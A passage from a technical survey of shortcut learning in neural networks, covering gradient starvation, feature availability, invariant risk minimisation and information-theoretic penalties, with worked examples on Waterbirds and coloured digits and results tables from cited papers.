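A correlation also doesn't establish that extractability causes the model's choice of cue. A cue that appears in every word of a passage, such as capital letters, may be easy to probe and may also influence fine-tuning for some other reason. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation, and suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes one cue easier to extract, then checking whether its choice changes. Warstadt and colleagues did vary the amount of pretraining text, but adding text changes how easily every cue can be extracted at once.

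Two of the Qwen3 results suggest that there are other causes. When confident texts were happy and hedged ones sad, the model learned mood, but when the pairing was reversed, it learned confidence. If each cue had a fixed extractability, the model should have learned the same cue both times. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it, even though the representation of the passage hardly changed.

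## What gradient training does once a shortcut predicts the label

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss on the current examples. It doesn't compare two cues and pick the one with the shorter description. The cue the network learns first therefore affects how much the later steps can change.

### How hard each example pushes

A two-class classifier computes a score for each image and converts it into a probability. Let m be the score in favour of the correct label, so m is positive when the classifier is right. The cross-entropy loss for two classes, also known as logistic loss, is ln(1 + e^(−m)) nats. Its slope is

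−1/(1 + e^m) = −(probability given to the wrong label).

At each step, an example changes a weight in proportion to the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label, multiplied by the weight's effect on m. An image that the classifier labels correctly with near certainty therefore hardly changes the weights.

Before training, the classifier in the running example gives both labels 50%, so each of the 1,000 images pushes with strength 0.5. Once it has learned the background and gives 95% to the class that matches it, the 950 matching images push with strength 0.05 each, or 47.5 in total. The 50 mismatched images push with strength 0.95 each, also 47.5 in total. The average strength has fallen from 0.5 to 0.095, and half of the remaining push comes from 5% of the images.

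The average push can't reach zero as long as the classifier uses only the background. If the classifier became completely certain of the background's class, the matching images would stop pushing, but the mismatched ones would push with full strength, for an average of 0.05. Its confidence instead settles at 95%, where the two groups' opposing pushes on the background's weight cancel. All 1,000 images push the bird's weight in the same direction, because the bird always matches the label. The classifier can therefore still learn the bird, but with about a fifth of the original push.

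If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share a of the images, the average push at the balance point is 2a(1 − a):

| Images in which S agrees with the label | Left for C (bits) | Average push | Push compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 95% | 0.286 | 0.095 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.020 | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | approaches 0 | approaches 0% |

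So bits left over do become learning signal left over, but the signal shrinks faster than the bits.

A large network can also memorise the 50 exceptions. Their push then disappears, the classifier can rely more confidently on the background for the other 950 images, and the total push approaches zero without the network using the bird. This may partly explain why the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly but still failed on many new images where the bird and background didn't match.

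### The effect of scale

The shrinking push doesn't explain why the network learns the background first, because learning the bird would shrink it even further.

A classifier with only two weights shows what can change the order. It multiplies the bird cue and the background cue, each +1 or −1, by their own weights and adds the results. When both weights are zero, the average gradient has size 0.5 for the bird's weight and 0.45 for the background's, because the mismatched images push the background's weight in the opposite direction. The bird's weight stays larger throughout training, so the classifier never gets a mismatched image wrong.

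Now suppose the background's values are +10 and −10, a crude stand-in for a lake that fills most of the picture. This makes the push on its weight ten times as large, and each change in the weight has ten times the effect on the score. The background's contribution therefore starts growing 90 times as fast as the bird's. If we measure training time as the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the classifier assigns 92% probability to the background's class after about 0.2 units. The bird doesn't overtake the background until about 24 units, and until then the classifier gets every mismatched image wrong.

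The change of scale reverses the order in which the classifier learns the cues, but it doesn't change any entropy in the running example, since dividing by ten recovers the original values. It also doesn't change the usable information for linear models, because a linear model can use a weight one tenth the size.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation*. The paper considers a class in which one feature appears in every example and another in only some. As the network learns the frequent feature, the gradient for the rarer one shrinks, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

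Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the idea into a theory for cross-entropy loss. They assume the network is so wide that its weights barely move during training, so its output changes approximately linearly with the weights (the neural tangent kernel regime). They build a matrix of how much each weight affects the output for each training example, with the sign set by the label. A singular value decomposition, U S Vᵀ, splits this matrix into separate features. Each feature has a strength s, and U gives how much of it each example contains. The network's response to a feature, z, measures how strongly the network's outputs on the training set express that feature.

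The next step rewrites the loss on each example as a maximum:

ln(1 + e^(−m)) = max over α of [H(α) − αm].

Here H(α) is the entropy, in nats, of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The maximum is at α = 1/(1 + e^m), which is the example's push. Pezeshki and colleagues can therefore follow the pushes during training instead of the weights. With a penalty λ on large weights, known as weight decay, and a learning rate η, the pushes obey

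dα/dt = η [ln((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) α U S² Uᵀ].

The last term links examples that share a feature, and links them more strongly when the feature is stronger. As the network learns a strong feature, the gradient from every example containing that feature shrinks. This leaves less gradient for learning a weaker feature in the same examples.

They say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the network's final response to the second. Their main theorem proves that this happens for two slightly overlapping features when the stronger one gets stronger still:

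dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0 if s₁² > s₂².

When two cues both always predict the label correctly and have scale 1, training with weight decay of 0.1 per example leaves each contributing 1.06 to the final score. If one cue is ten times as large, the other contributes only 0.05. The cues are perfectly redundant either way, so no bit count distinguishes the two cases.

The theorem describes only where training ends under weight decay, not the order of learning, and it relies on the wide-network approximation. Hermann and colleagues also object that "strength" mixes predictivity with availability, so the theorem doesn't separate their effects.

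### Experiments on starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer network on points that form two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes. The network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't restore the curved boundary.

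The proposed remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces weight decay with a penalty on large output scores. In the theory, this removes the links between examples, so each example's push on the weights evolves independently. In practice, it stops the network from becoming so confident that these pushes vanish.

They tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits. When the images contained colour but no digit, both networks trained on coloured digits scored 9.4%. The network trained with spectral decoupling had therefore still learned colour, but its predictions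 from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could also affect the result.

This experiment is weaker evidence for starvation than it seems. If the two halves are equally large, colour is right 85% of the time in training and shape only 75%, so colour gives 0.39 bits of information about the label and shape gives 0.19. The best predictor for the training data would follow colour whenever the two disagreed, so ordinary training should fail here even without starvation. The researchers also acknowledge that they used the test environment to choose the settings for every method.

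Their other test used celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty had four settings to tune.

Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation may also help when the test data resemble the training data, by protecting a network from overfitting to weak features. They illustrate the harmful case with a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Learning to follow the arrows does no harm in itself, but it leaves the network with no training signal for learning chess.

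### Varying predictivity and availability separately

To isolate the effect of availability, Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended cue. Each number tended to be positive for one class and negative for the other, and the distance between the classes set that number's predictivity.

Two operations changed availability. *Amplification* multiplies a number by a constant before placing it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input. *Nesting* passes the number through layers of a random network, so a learner has to undo more steps to recover it. Neither operation changes how the number relates to the label.

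A trained model may use the shortcut simply because it helps, so the researchers compared each model with the statistically best classifier. They tested both on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers. A model's reliance score is 1 if its answers depend only on the sign of the shortcut and −1 if they depend only on the sign of the intended cue. *Shortcut bias* is the model's score minus the best classifier's score.

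The intended cue predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks preferred whichever cue was more amplified. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer with a ReLU or tanh activation was enough to produce it.

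The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two numbers, and varied their sizes. ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape when both were equally predictive. At an availability ratio of four to one, it showed a shortcut bias even when the shortcut was less predictive.

They also trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched images fell much further than it would for the best classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these images. Because they changed the background's size and colour directly, this is good evidence that both matter in addition to the background's correlation with the label.

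Their theoretical account also uses the neural tangent kernel. It asks how much a wide two-layer network's predictions change when one feature's scale changes. In a linear network, the predictions are equally sensitive to both features, whatever their scales. In a ReLU network, they are more sensitive to feature 1 if

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a is a feature's scale and μ is half the distance between its class averages, so μ grows with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore wins if its scale is at least 24% larger.

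The formula gives the direction of the bias better than its size, because the two sensitivities agree in their first eight derivatives and differ only in the ninth, and because the proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. What is said about linear models also needs a qualification, since scale had little effect on the two-weight classifier's final solution but a very large effect on how long training took to reach it.

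### A shortcut learned before an XOR signal

These theories avoid most of the difficulty of real training by keeping the network close to linear in its weights. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network in which both layers learn by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step.

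Each input has d coordinates with values +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, so neither predicts it alone. The third coordinate is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining coordinates are random. If λ is 5%, every bit count is the same as in the running example, with the XOR pair in place of the bird.

The proof follows training through three stages:

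1. In a very short first stage, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes on the same sign as its output weight, so that the neuron votes for the label the shortcut indicates.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially, until the network's predictions on typical inputs depend only on the shortcut.
3. For the rest of training, the shortcut weights grow more slowly, because most examples now push very little. The same lack of push suppresses the XOR signal.

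In the second stage, nothing suppresses the XOR signal yet. Its weights multiply at a similar rate to the shortcut's, but the shortcut's weights have a head start. The gradient immediately pushes a random neuron's weight on the shortcut coordinate, but barely pushes its weights on the XOR coordinates, because each of these is unrelated to the label until the neuron happens to combine them in the right way. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the head start is about √d, or a factor of 100 for 10,000 coordinates.

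The main theorem shows that after enough training to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, a model trained with the shortcut approaches 100% accuracy on examples where the shortcut is right and zero on examples where it is wrong. The theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of coordinates grows. It therefore covers nearly perfect shortcuts in very large inputs, not a fixed 95% shortcut. Only the third stage needs this condition, so the proof that the shortcut is learned first also holds for a fixed λ.

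### When the second cue catches up

LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation for fixed λ. In one run with 100 coordinates and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, the XOR signal stayed suppressed. With weaker shortcuts, some neurons began to learn the XOR signal around step 500. The neurons then split into groups, one for each cue. The shortcut group remained even when the network classified both kinds of example correctly.

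The calculation follows one idealised neuron. Its shortcut weight stops growing when the network gives the shortcut's label a probability of 1 − λ, which is the balance point at 95% in the running example. From there, the XOR signal grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The first factor is the average push, which is 0.095 when λ is 5%. A signal that starts at 0.01 overtakes a 75% shortcut after about 11 units of training time, a 95% shortcut after 18 and a 99% shortcut after 59. It never overtakes a perfect shortcut, because the rate is then zero.

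This is the clearest link between information and gradients in these results, because the shortcut's error rate determines both the remaining label entropy and the size of the gradient toward learning the second cue. But the calculation starts with the shortcut already learned and ignores how other neurons behave. It also assumes training on fresh examples, so the network can't memorise the exceptions. In a network that sees the same images many times, memorising them would remove much of that gradient.

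### Penalties and extra parameters

Regularisation and network size can also change how much a model relies on a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study this for models trained with squared error. In their linear setting, the label depends only on the core part of the input, apart from noise, and the spurious part is correlated with the core. They measure reliance by replacing the core part with an unrelated one and checking whether the model's output still varies with the original label.

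On average, linear regression has no such reliance if it has enough data and no penalty on large weights. A *ridge* penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, introduces some. In a squared-error version of the running example with unlimited data, the unpenalised solution puts a weight of 1 on the bird and 0 on the background. With a penalty of 1, the bird contributes 0.37 and the background 0.28, because the penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one. If the background is ten times as large, the bird contributes 0.17 and the background 0.74, and the model follows the background whenever the two cues disagree.

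Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty that gives the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious part is positive and increases with the penalty. The penalty reduces overfitting to noise, and the spurious part helps predict labels in test data from the same source. Tuning the penalty on such data can therefore make a model more dependent on a shortcut.

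They then analyse a network with a fixed random first layer and a trained output layer. If the network has many more hidden units than training examples, its predictions match those of linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when training uses no penalty. This implicit penalty grows as the activation function becomes more nonlinear and shrinks as the number of examples grows. In a simulation without an explicit penalty, a tanh network relied on the spurious part, while a network with an almost linear activation hardly used it.

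This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that nonlinear networks have more shortcut bias than linear models, though the mechanism may not be the same, since the theory requires a first layer that is never trained. It also means that adding parameters isn't the same as reducing regularisation, because the extra parameters in this model add a penalty of their own.

### Batch size

The optimiser may also matter. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that on coloured digits, smaller batches, which make each step noisier, reduced shortcut bias, while adding random noise to the images increased it.

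To explain the effect of batch size, they model each training example as a player in a game. Each player can push the weights towards the shortcut or the core feature, and its payoff is the drop in its own loss. They conclude that training on the whole dataset at once favours the shortcut, while using small batches favours the core feature.

The explanation makes the strong assumptions that separate groups of neurons for the two features already exist and that the examples' pushes keep a constant angle to the direction of training. Small batches also can't be a sufficient remedy in general, since LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that training on batches can keep a network on the shortcut. Their theorem uses large batches, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. The experiment gives reason to think that batch size influences shortcut learning, but the game-theoretic proof doesn't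 yet reliably explain why.

### Bit counts and the order of learning

Architecture, feature scale and optimiser determine which cue a network learns first. The probabilities in the data determine how many bits remain to be learned after that cue, which helps determine how slowly the network learns the other. Changing the background's scale, the network's depth or the activation function can change which cue the network relies on without changing any bit count. The XOR task has the same bit counts as the running example, but its intended cue is much harder to learn at first because no single coordinate reveals it.

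The best reply is that description length, when measured for a particular learner, already reflects all of these influences. Marty and colleagues computed it by training the network on increasing amounts of data. Anything that helps the network learn the background from fewer examples, such as a larger scale, therefore also shortens the background's description length. The XOR signal takes longer to learn than the linear shortcut, so its description length is greater.

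The reply can even account for the theorem about XOR. As the shortcut approaches perfection, the remaining label entropy approaches zero, and the crossover sample size grows far beyond the amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR alone. The crossover sample size and the idealised neuron's catch-up time grow by similar factors, 3.5 and 3.2, when the shortcut strengthens from 95% to 99%. The factors differ more between 75% and 95%, where they are 2.8 and 1.6.

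This answers the objection that an information-based account must ignore the learner, but it doesn't make description length the cause of the order in which cues are learned. Making the background ten times as large shortens its code only because gradient descent then learns it faster, and the gradient calculation explains why. Measuring one cue at a time also misses interactions. For example, the gradient for learning the bird shrinks once the network has learned the background, and shortcut neurons persist after the network has learned XOR.

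Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data could be used to test directly whether description length predicts the level of amplification at which networks switch from the intended cue to the shortcut. One could measure each cue's description length separately at every level, then compare the resulting prediction with one based on the size of each cue's gradient at the start of training, which requires no learning curve. If description length predicted the switch better, it would contain information about the learner that the first gradients do not.

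## Why training data alone cannot mark a cue as spurious

Gradients and description lengths can help predict which cue a network will use, but they can't determine whether it should use that cue. In Waterbirds, the classifier is meant to look at the birds, but nothing in the images and labels specifies this.

### Exchanging the names

Take two cues that each point to one of two classes and are equally reliable. Within a class, let each cue be right in a share a of the images, and let both be right together in a share b. Then S alone is right in a − b of the images, and so is C alone. Exchanging the names S and C leaves the joint distribution of label and cues unchanged, so it also leaves every information measure computed from that distribution unchanged. I(Y;C|S) equals I(Y;S|C), and each cue has as much unique information as the other. (Cues with more than two values can be equally accurate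 without being interchangeable, so for them the argument requires the joint distribution itself to be symmetric.)

Shape and location are tied in this way in the stars and moons example, where a and b are both 1. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this kind of problem its usual name, *underspecified*, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A task is underspecified if several solutions do equally well on data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere.

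Measures that depend on the learner can distinguish two equally predictive cues, because a network may find one easier to read. But they identify the easier cue regardless of which one the researchers intended. When Murali and colleagues put digits above pictures of clothing, ResNet-18 used the digits. If they had called the digits the intended cue, every measurement would have been the same, but the network's choice would have counted as a success.

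### When the intended cue predicts better

The running example has no such tie, because the bird predicts the label better than the background does. As the crossover calculation showed, enough training data can therefore favour the bird even if no one marks the background as a shortcut.

This works only because the more predictive cue is also the intended one. Suppose the same photographs came from a habitat survey, and the annotators were supposed to record water or land but based their labels on the bird instead. The labels would match the bird in every image and the habitat in 95% of them, as before. But now the background is the intended cue, the bird is the shortcut, and more data pushes the model towards the shortcut.

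Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, make the same point with two imperfect cues, the shape and colour of a digit. In their data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, and the two err independently within each class. Two different processes can produce these data:

- Shape determines the label, apart from 25% random errors. Colour then follows the label, with 80% reliability in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
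- Colour determines the label, apart from 15% random errors. Shape then follows the label, with 80% reliability in one half and 70% in the other.

Mixing the halves gives both processes the same distribution, so no amount of mixed data can distinguish them. If shape is the intended cue, the better predictor is the wrong one to learn. Lin and colleagues also prove that, for any mixed distribution of this kind, another process would generate the same data but make some of the spurious features stable.

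### Competing definitions of "spurious"

Many papers call a shortcut a spurious feature, but their definitions of "spurious" differ. In statistics, a correlation is usually spurious if it isn't causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which are related because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide wouldn't brighten the night, but the relationship is stable enough to use for prediction, so a cue can be spurious in this sense without being a shortcut.

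Murali and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the test data. The background in the running example is spurious by this definition because backgrounds are random in deployment. Applying the definition requires knowing the deployment conditions. If people used the model only on photographs from the training source, the same background wouldn't be spurious.

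Another approach is to consider the effect of changing the cue. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) describes causal methods based on the fact that changing a spurious attribute doesn't change the label. This suits Waterbirds, since a gull pasted onto a forest background is still a waterbird. It works less well when the intended cue is an effect of the label. Erasing the signs of a collapsed lung from an X-ray leaves the lung collapsed, so this test would also count the signs a radiologist looks for as spurious.

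*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* uses conditional independence. S is spurious if

I(Y;S|C) > 0 in training and I(Y;S|C) = 0 in deployment.

The shortcut must provide information beyond the intended cue during training and none afterwards. The paper applies this to models that predict which of two search algorithms will do better on an optimisation problem. Both algorithms only compare which candidate solutions are better, so stretching the scale of the scores doesn't affect them, but it changes many of the numerical features that describe the problem. A model given all the features had an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model limited to features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both. The model with the shortcut did better on the ordinary test, and the researchers could identify the shortcut only because they knew how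 the algorithms work.

This definition covers the blurred photographs, where the background adds 0.298 bits to what the bird provides, but not the running example, where I(Y;S|C) is already zero in training. Like unique information, the definition therefore misses shortcuts that the best predictor doesn't need.

The definitions disagree even on simple cases:

| Cue | Link to the label disappears in deployment | Changing the cue leaves the label unchanged | Adds information only in training |
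|---|---|---|---|
| Background, sharp photographs | yes | yes | no |
| Background, blurred photographs | yes | yes | yes |
| Tide, as a predictor of light at night | no | yes | no |

Entropy alone can't replace these definitions. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) calls an attribute B spurious if H(Y|B) is close to zero. In the running example, H(Y|B) is exactly zero for the bird and 0.286 bits for the background. The paper avoids calling the bird spurious because it applies the condition only to a list of known bias attributes, so whoever writes the list decides beforehand which attributes can count as spurious.

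### What several environments add

Data from several sources, or *environments*, can provide some of the missing information. Suppose the background is right 95% of the time in one environment and 75% in another, and the two are equally common. Over the mixed data it is right 85% of the time, which leaves 0.610 bits of label entropy. A predictor that knows the environment E can trust the background more in one and less in the other, which leaves (0.286 + 0.811)/2 = 0.549 bits. So

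I(Y;E|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|S,E) = 0.061 bits.

Knowing the environment does not help a predictor that uses the bird, because the bird leaves no uncertainty about the label. An imperfect cue can pass the same test if it is equally reliable in every environment. When shape determines the label in Lin and colleagues' data, it leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty in both halves, so knowing the environment does not help. Colour fails the test, but only by 0.014 bits. When colour determines the label, shape fails by 0.010 bits. Comparing the environments therefore distinguishes two processes that look identical in the mixed data, although the differences are small.

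*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this idea into a training method. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state it as a search for a representation Φ and a classifier w that

minimise the average loss over the environments,
provided that w is the best classifier on Φ in every environment.

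With cross-entropy loss and a flexible enough classifier, the condition is equivalent to I(Y;E|Φ(X)) = 0. A representation that keeps only the background violates it, because the best classifier would assign 95% probability in one environment and 75% in the other. In practice, the method replaces the condition with a penalty that grows when rescaling the classifier's output would lower the loss in any one environment.

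Lin and colleagues tested IRM on coloured digits from both of their processes. In the test images, the spurious cue matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Accuracy when shape is intended | Accuracy when colour is intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Inferred environments (EIIL) | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the intended cue alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

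Only IRM did well on both datasets, and it was the only method in the table that received the environment labels.

EIIL, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), tries to do without environment labels. It trains an ordinary classifier and then splits the data into groups across which that classifier's predictions are as unstable as possible. If the classifier uses only the shortcut, the best split puts the images in which the shortcut matches the label in one group and the rest in another. In the running example, knowing the group as well as the background would remove all 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the label that remain when only the background is known. But the method assumes that the ordinary classifier relies on the shortcut. When colour was the intended cue, the classifier mostly relied on colour, and EIIL led the final model away from it.

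*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) describes a case with two environments. The intended cue has a noise level of 0.2 in both, and the shortcut has 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. The cues are easy to tell apart with environment labels, but when the data are mixed, both have a noise level of exactly 0.2. Two methods for inferring the environments failed and did worse than ordinary training.

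Environment labels aren't enough if the data are divided in the wrong way. Suppose one environment contains clear photographs, in which the bird always predicts the label correctly, and the other contains foggy ones, in which it does so 80% of the time. The background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in both. Knowing the environment then reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.108 bits for a predictor that uses the bird and by nothing for one that uses the background, so the invariance condition rejects the bird and accepts the shortcut. Whoever divides the data has to judge which relationships should stay fixed. Lin and colleagues suggest using extra information, such as when or where the data were collected, but this helps only if the shortcut varies with that information and the intended relationship doesn't.

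### When invariance alone fails

In the running example, the invariance test rules out a representation that keeps only the background, but not one that keeps both the bird and the background. The bird determines the label in every environment, so H(Y|C,S) is already zero and knowing the environment can't lower it.

Ahuja and colleagues analyse a two-cue task that matches the running example. A linear classifier weights each cue separately, and any that gives the bird more weight than the background (in absolute size) gets every training image right. All such classifiers satisfy the invariance condition when the loss counts only errors. Adding environments of the same kind, even infinitely many, doesn't rule any of them out.

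This does no harm if deployment only rearranges birds and backgrounds that appeared in training, since the classifiers are still right on every combination. It matters when the background takes new values. Code each cue as 0 for land and 1 for water, and let the classifier answer "waterbird" if

bird + 0.5 × background > 0.75.

It gets all four combinations right. But if an unusually bright lake has a background value of 3, a landbird in front of it scores 1.5 and gets the wrong label.

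The failure extends beyond toy data. Ahuja and colleagues argue that in most datasets labelled by people, the intended cue contains all the information the input has about the label. Large networks may create a similar problem by memorising the training labels. If the loss is zero in every environment, the invariance penalty cannot detect any difference between environments, whichever cue the network uses on new images.

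They choose, among accurate invariant predictors, the one whose representation has the lowest entropy. In the running example, this rule drops the background, as the bottleneck objective does. Compression alone would be enough there, but it fails when a shortcut is both simpler and more predictive than the invariant features. Suppose the label is the XOR of two fair coins with 25% random errors, and a single-bit shortcut matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. The coins take 2 bits to store and predict the label less accurately, so compression alone would select the shortcut. The invariance condition rejects the shortcut because its accuracy differs between the environments.

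Ahuja and colleagues compared the two ideas and their combination on two sets of coloured digits and two sets of photographs. The figures are test accuracies in percent:

| Data | Ordinary training | With compression | With invariance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, shape determines the label | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Digits, noisy labels | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
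| COCO | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The results on digits fit the theory: invariance barely helped when shape determined the label, but helped a great deal when the labels were noisy. On both sets of photographs, compression alone did better than compression combined with invariance. Ahuja and colleagues think better tuning could close the gap on COCO.

The success of compression doesn't show that the networks discarded information about the shortcut. Because entropy is hard to optimise, the method penalises the variance of the representation instead. Applied to the output, this penalty resembles spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that the penalty speeds up gradient descent in the two-cue task. When the background is right 90% of the time, the penalised classifier reduces the background's weight to 0.1% of the bird's. In the same time,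 an unpenalised classifier still gives the background at least 9% of the bird's weight. Both would eventually reduce this share to zero, so the benefit in this case is speed.

### Penalising information about the shortcut

If someone can name the shortcut, training can target it directly. Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, add a penalty to the usual loss:

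loss + β I(Z;S|Y),

where Z is the network's representation and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Conditioning on the label matters because the intended cue is correlated with the shortcut. In the running example, a representation of the bird carries 0.714 bits about the background, so a penalty on I(Z;S) would discourage a network from recognising birds. Given the label, the bird provides no further information about the background, so the conditional penalty is zero. A representation of the background has a conditional penalty of 0.286 bits. But if the background matched the label in every image, the conditional penalty would be zero for every representation and couldn't discourage the shortcut.

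Seo and colleagues estimate the penalty with a second network used to detect the shortcut in the representation. The estimate is a lower bound on the information, so a small value could mean either that the information is gone or that the second network failed to detect it.

They tested the penalty on Waterbirds, on CelebA with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, and on FairFace with age as the label and race as the named shortcut.

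| Dataset | Estimated information, without → with penalty | Worst-group accuracy, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.435 → 0.111 | 53.2% → 67.4% |
| Waterbirds | 0.482 → 0.107 | 52.3% → 72.2% |
| FairFace | 0.019 → 0.004 | 16.9% → 18.5% |

The penalty clearly helped on the first two datasets. On FairFace there was little information about race to remove, probably because its creators had balanced the races.

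Still, less information about the shortcut doesn't always mean better accuracy. Doubling β on CelebA reduced the estimate of that information from 0.111 to 0.046, but worst-group accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.6%. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed to minimise the loss on the worst group, reached 77.6% while leaving the estimate at 0.409. Seo and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points by retraining only the last layer, which can't change the information in the representation below it. They conclude that accuracy is a poor measure of bias. Their result also shows that a network can represent a shortcut without relying on it much, so the penalty may remove more information than it needs to.

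The method requires a shortcut label on every training image and a person to decide which attribute, such as gender, to remove. In Lin and colleagues' data, it would remove either shape or colour, whichever the user named.

Seo and colleagues also propose a method that needs no such labels. They flip some of the training labels at random, which raised worst-group accuracy to 66.9% on CelebA but only to 58.2% on Waterbirds. Their explanation is that label noise destroys a larger share of the shortcut's information than of the true label's. They observed this on CelebA, but it isn't a general rule. The reverse happens in the running example, where flipping 20% of the labels raises the background's information from 71% of the bird's to 80% (0.222 bits against 0.278).

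Other methods need less information about the shortcut. According to *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?*, some need it only for the validation data, which researchers use to choose settings. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses no shortcut labels. It takes held-out images from different classes that a trained model assigns to the same class, and looks for features these images share. It treats those features as shortcuts and retrains the model's last layer so that they no longer predict the label.

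If the model mistakes a landbird on a lake for a waterbird, the error would reveal the background as a feature the two classes share. But the model might also confuse the two birds because their bills are similar, and the bill is part of the intended cue. The method assumes that features shared across classes are irrelevant, whereas other methods use labels to identify irrelevant features.

### Evidence from 2026

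Whether environments help depends on how much they differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this with a diversity parameter γ, which is zero when the shortcut behaves the same way everywhere. In their linear model, no amount of data can then identify the intended part of the input. When the environments differ in enough directions, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

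k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number that make up the intended part, and |E| is the number of environments. Halving the diversity quadruples the data needed. Doubling the number of equally diverse environments halves the data needed from each, so the total stays the same.

Even with enough data, finding the intended part may take too much computation to be practical. Zhou and colleagues construct tasks in which an exhaustive search finds it from a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. In separate simulations with 20 input dimensions, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient method. These are worst cases, and the paper also lists conditions under which efficient methods work.

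IRM did modestly better than ordinary training on coloured digits. With 500 training images, it reached 72% accuracy on images with a different colour pattern, compared with 69% for ordinary training and 82% for a network trained on greyscale images. With 2,000 training images, the accuracies were 91%, 90% and 93% respectively.

Zhou and colleagues also compared worst-group accuracy at low and high diversity:

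| Data | Diversity | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | low | 54% | 61% | – |
| Coloured digits | high | 76% | 84% | – |
| CelebA | low | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA | high | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | low | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds | high | 84% | 86% | 87% |

IRM and group DRO both beat ordinary training throughout, and group DRO did best wherever the researchers tried it. But the CelebA and Waterbirds results are weak evidence that diversity itself helps. In those datasets, "low diversity" means that all environments share a strong shortcut, and "high diversity" means that the researchers removed this shared bias. Ordinary training therefore improved too, by 13 and 16 points, and IRM's advantage shrank from 6 points to 1 or 2.

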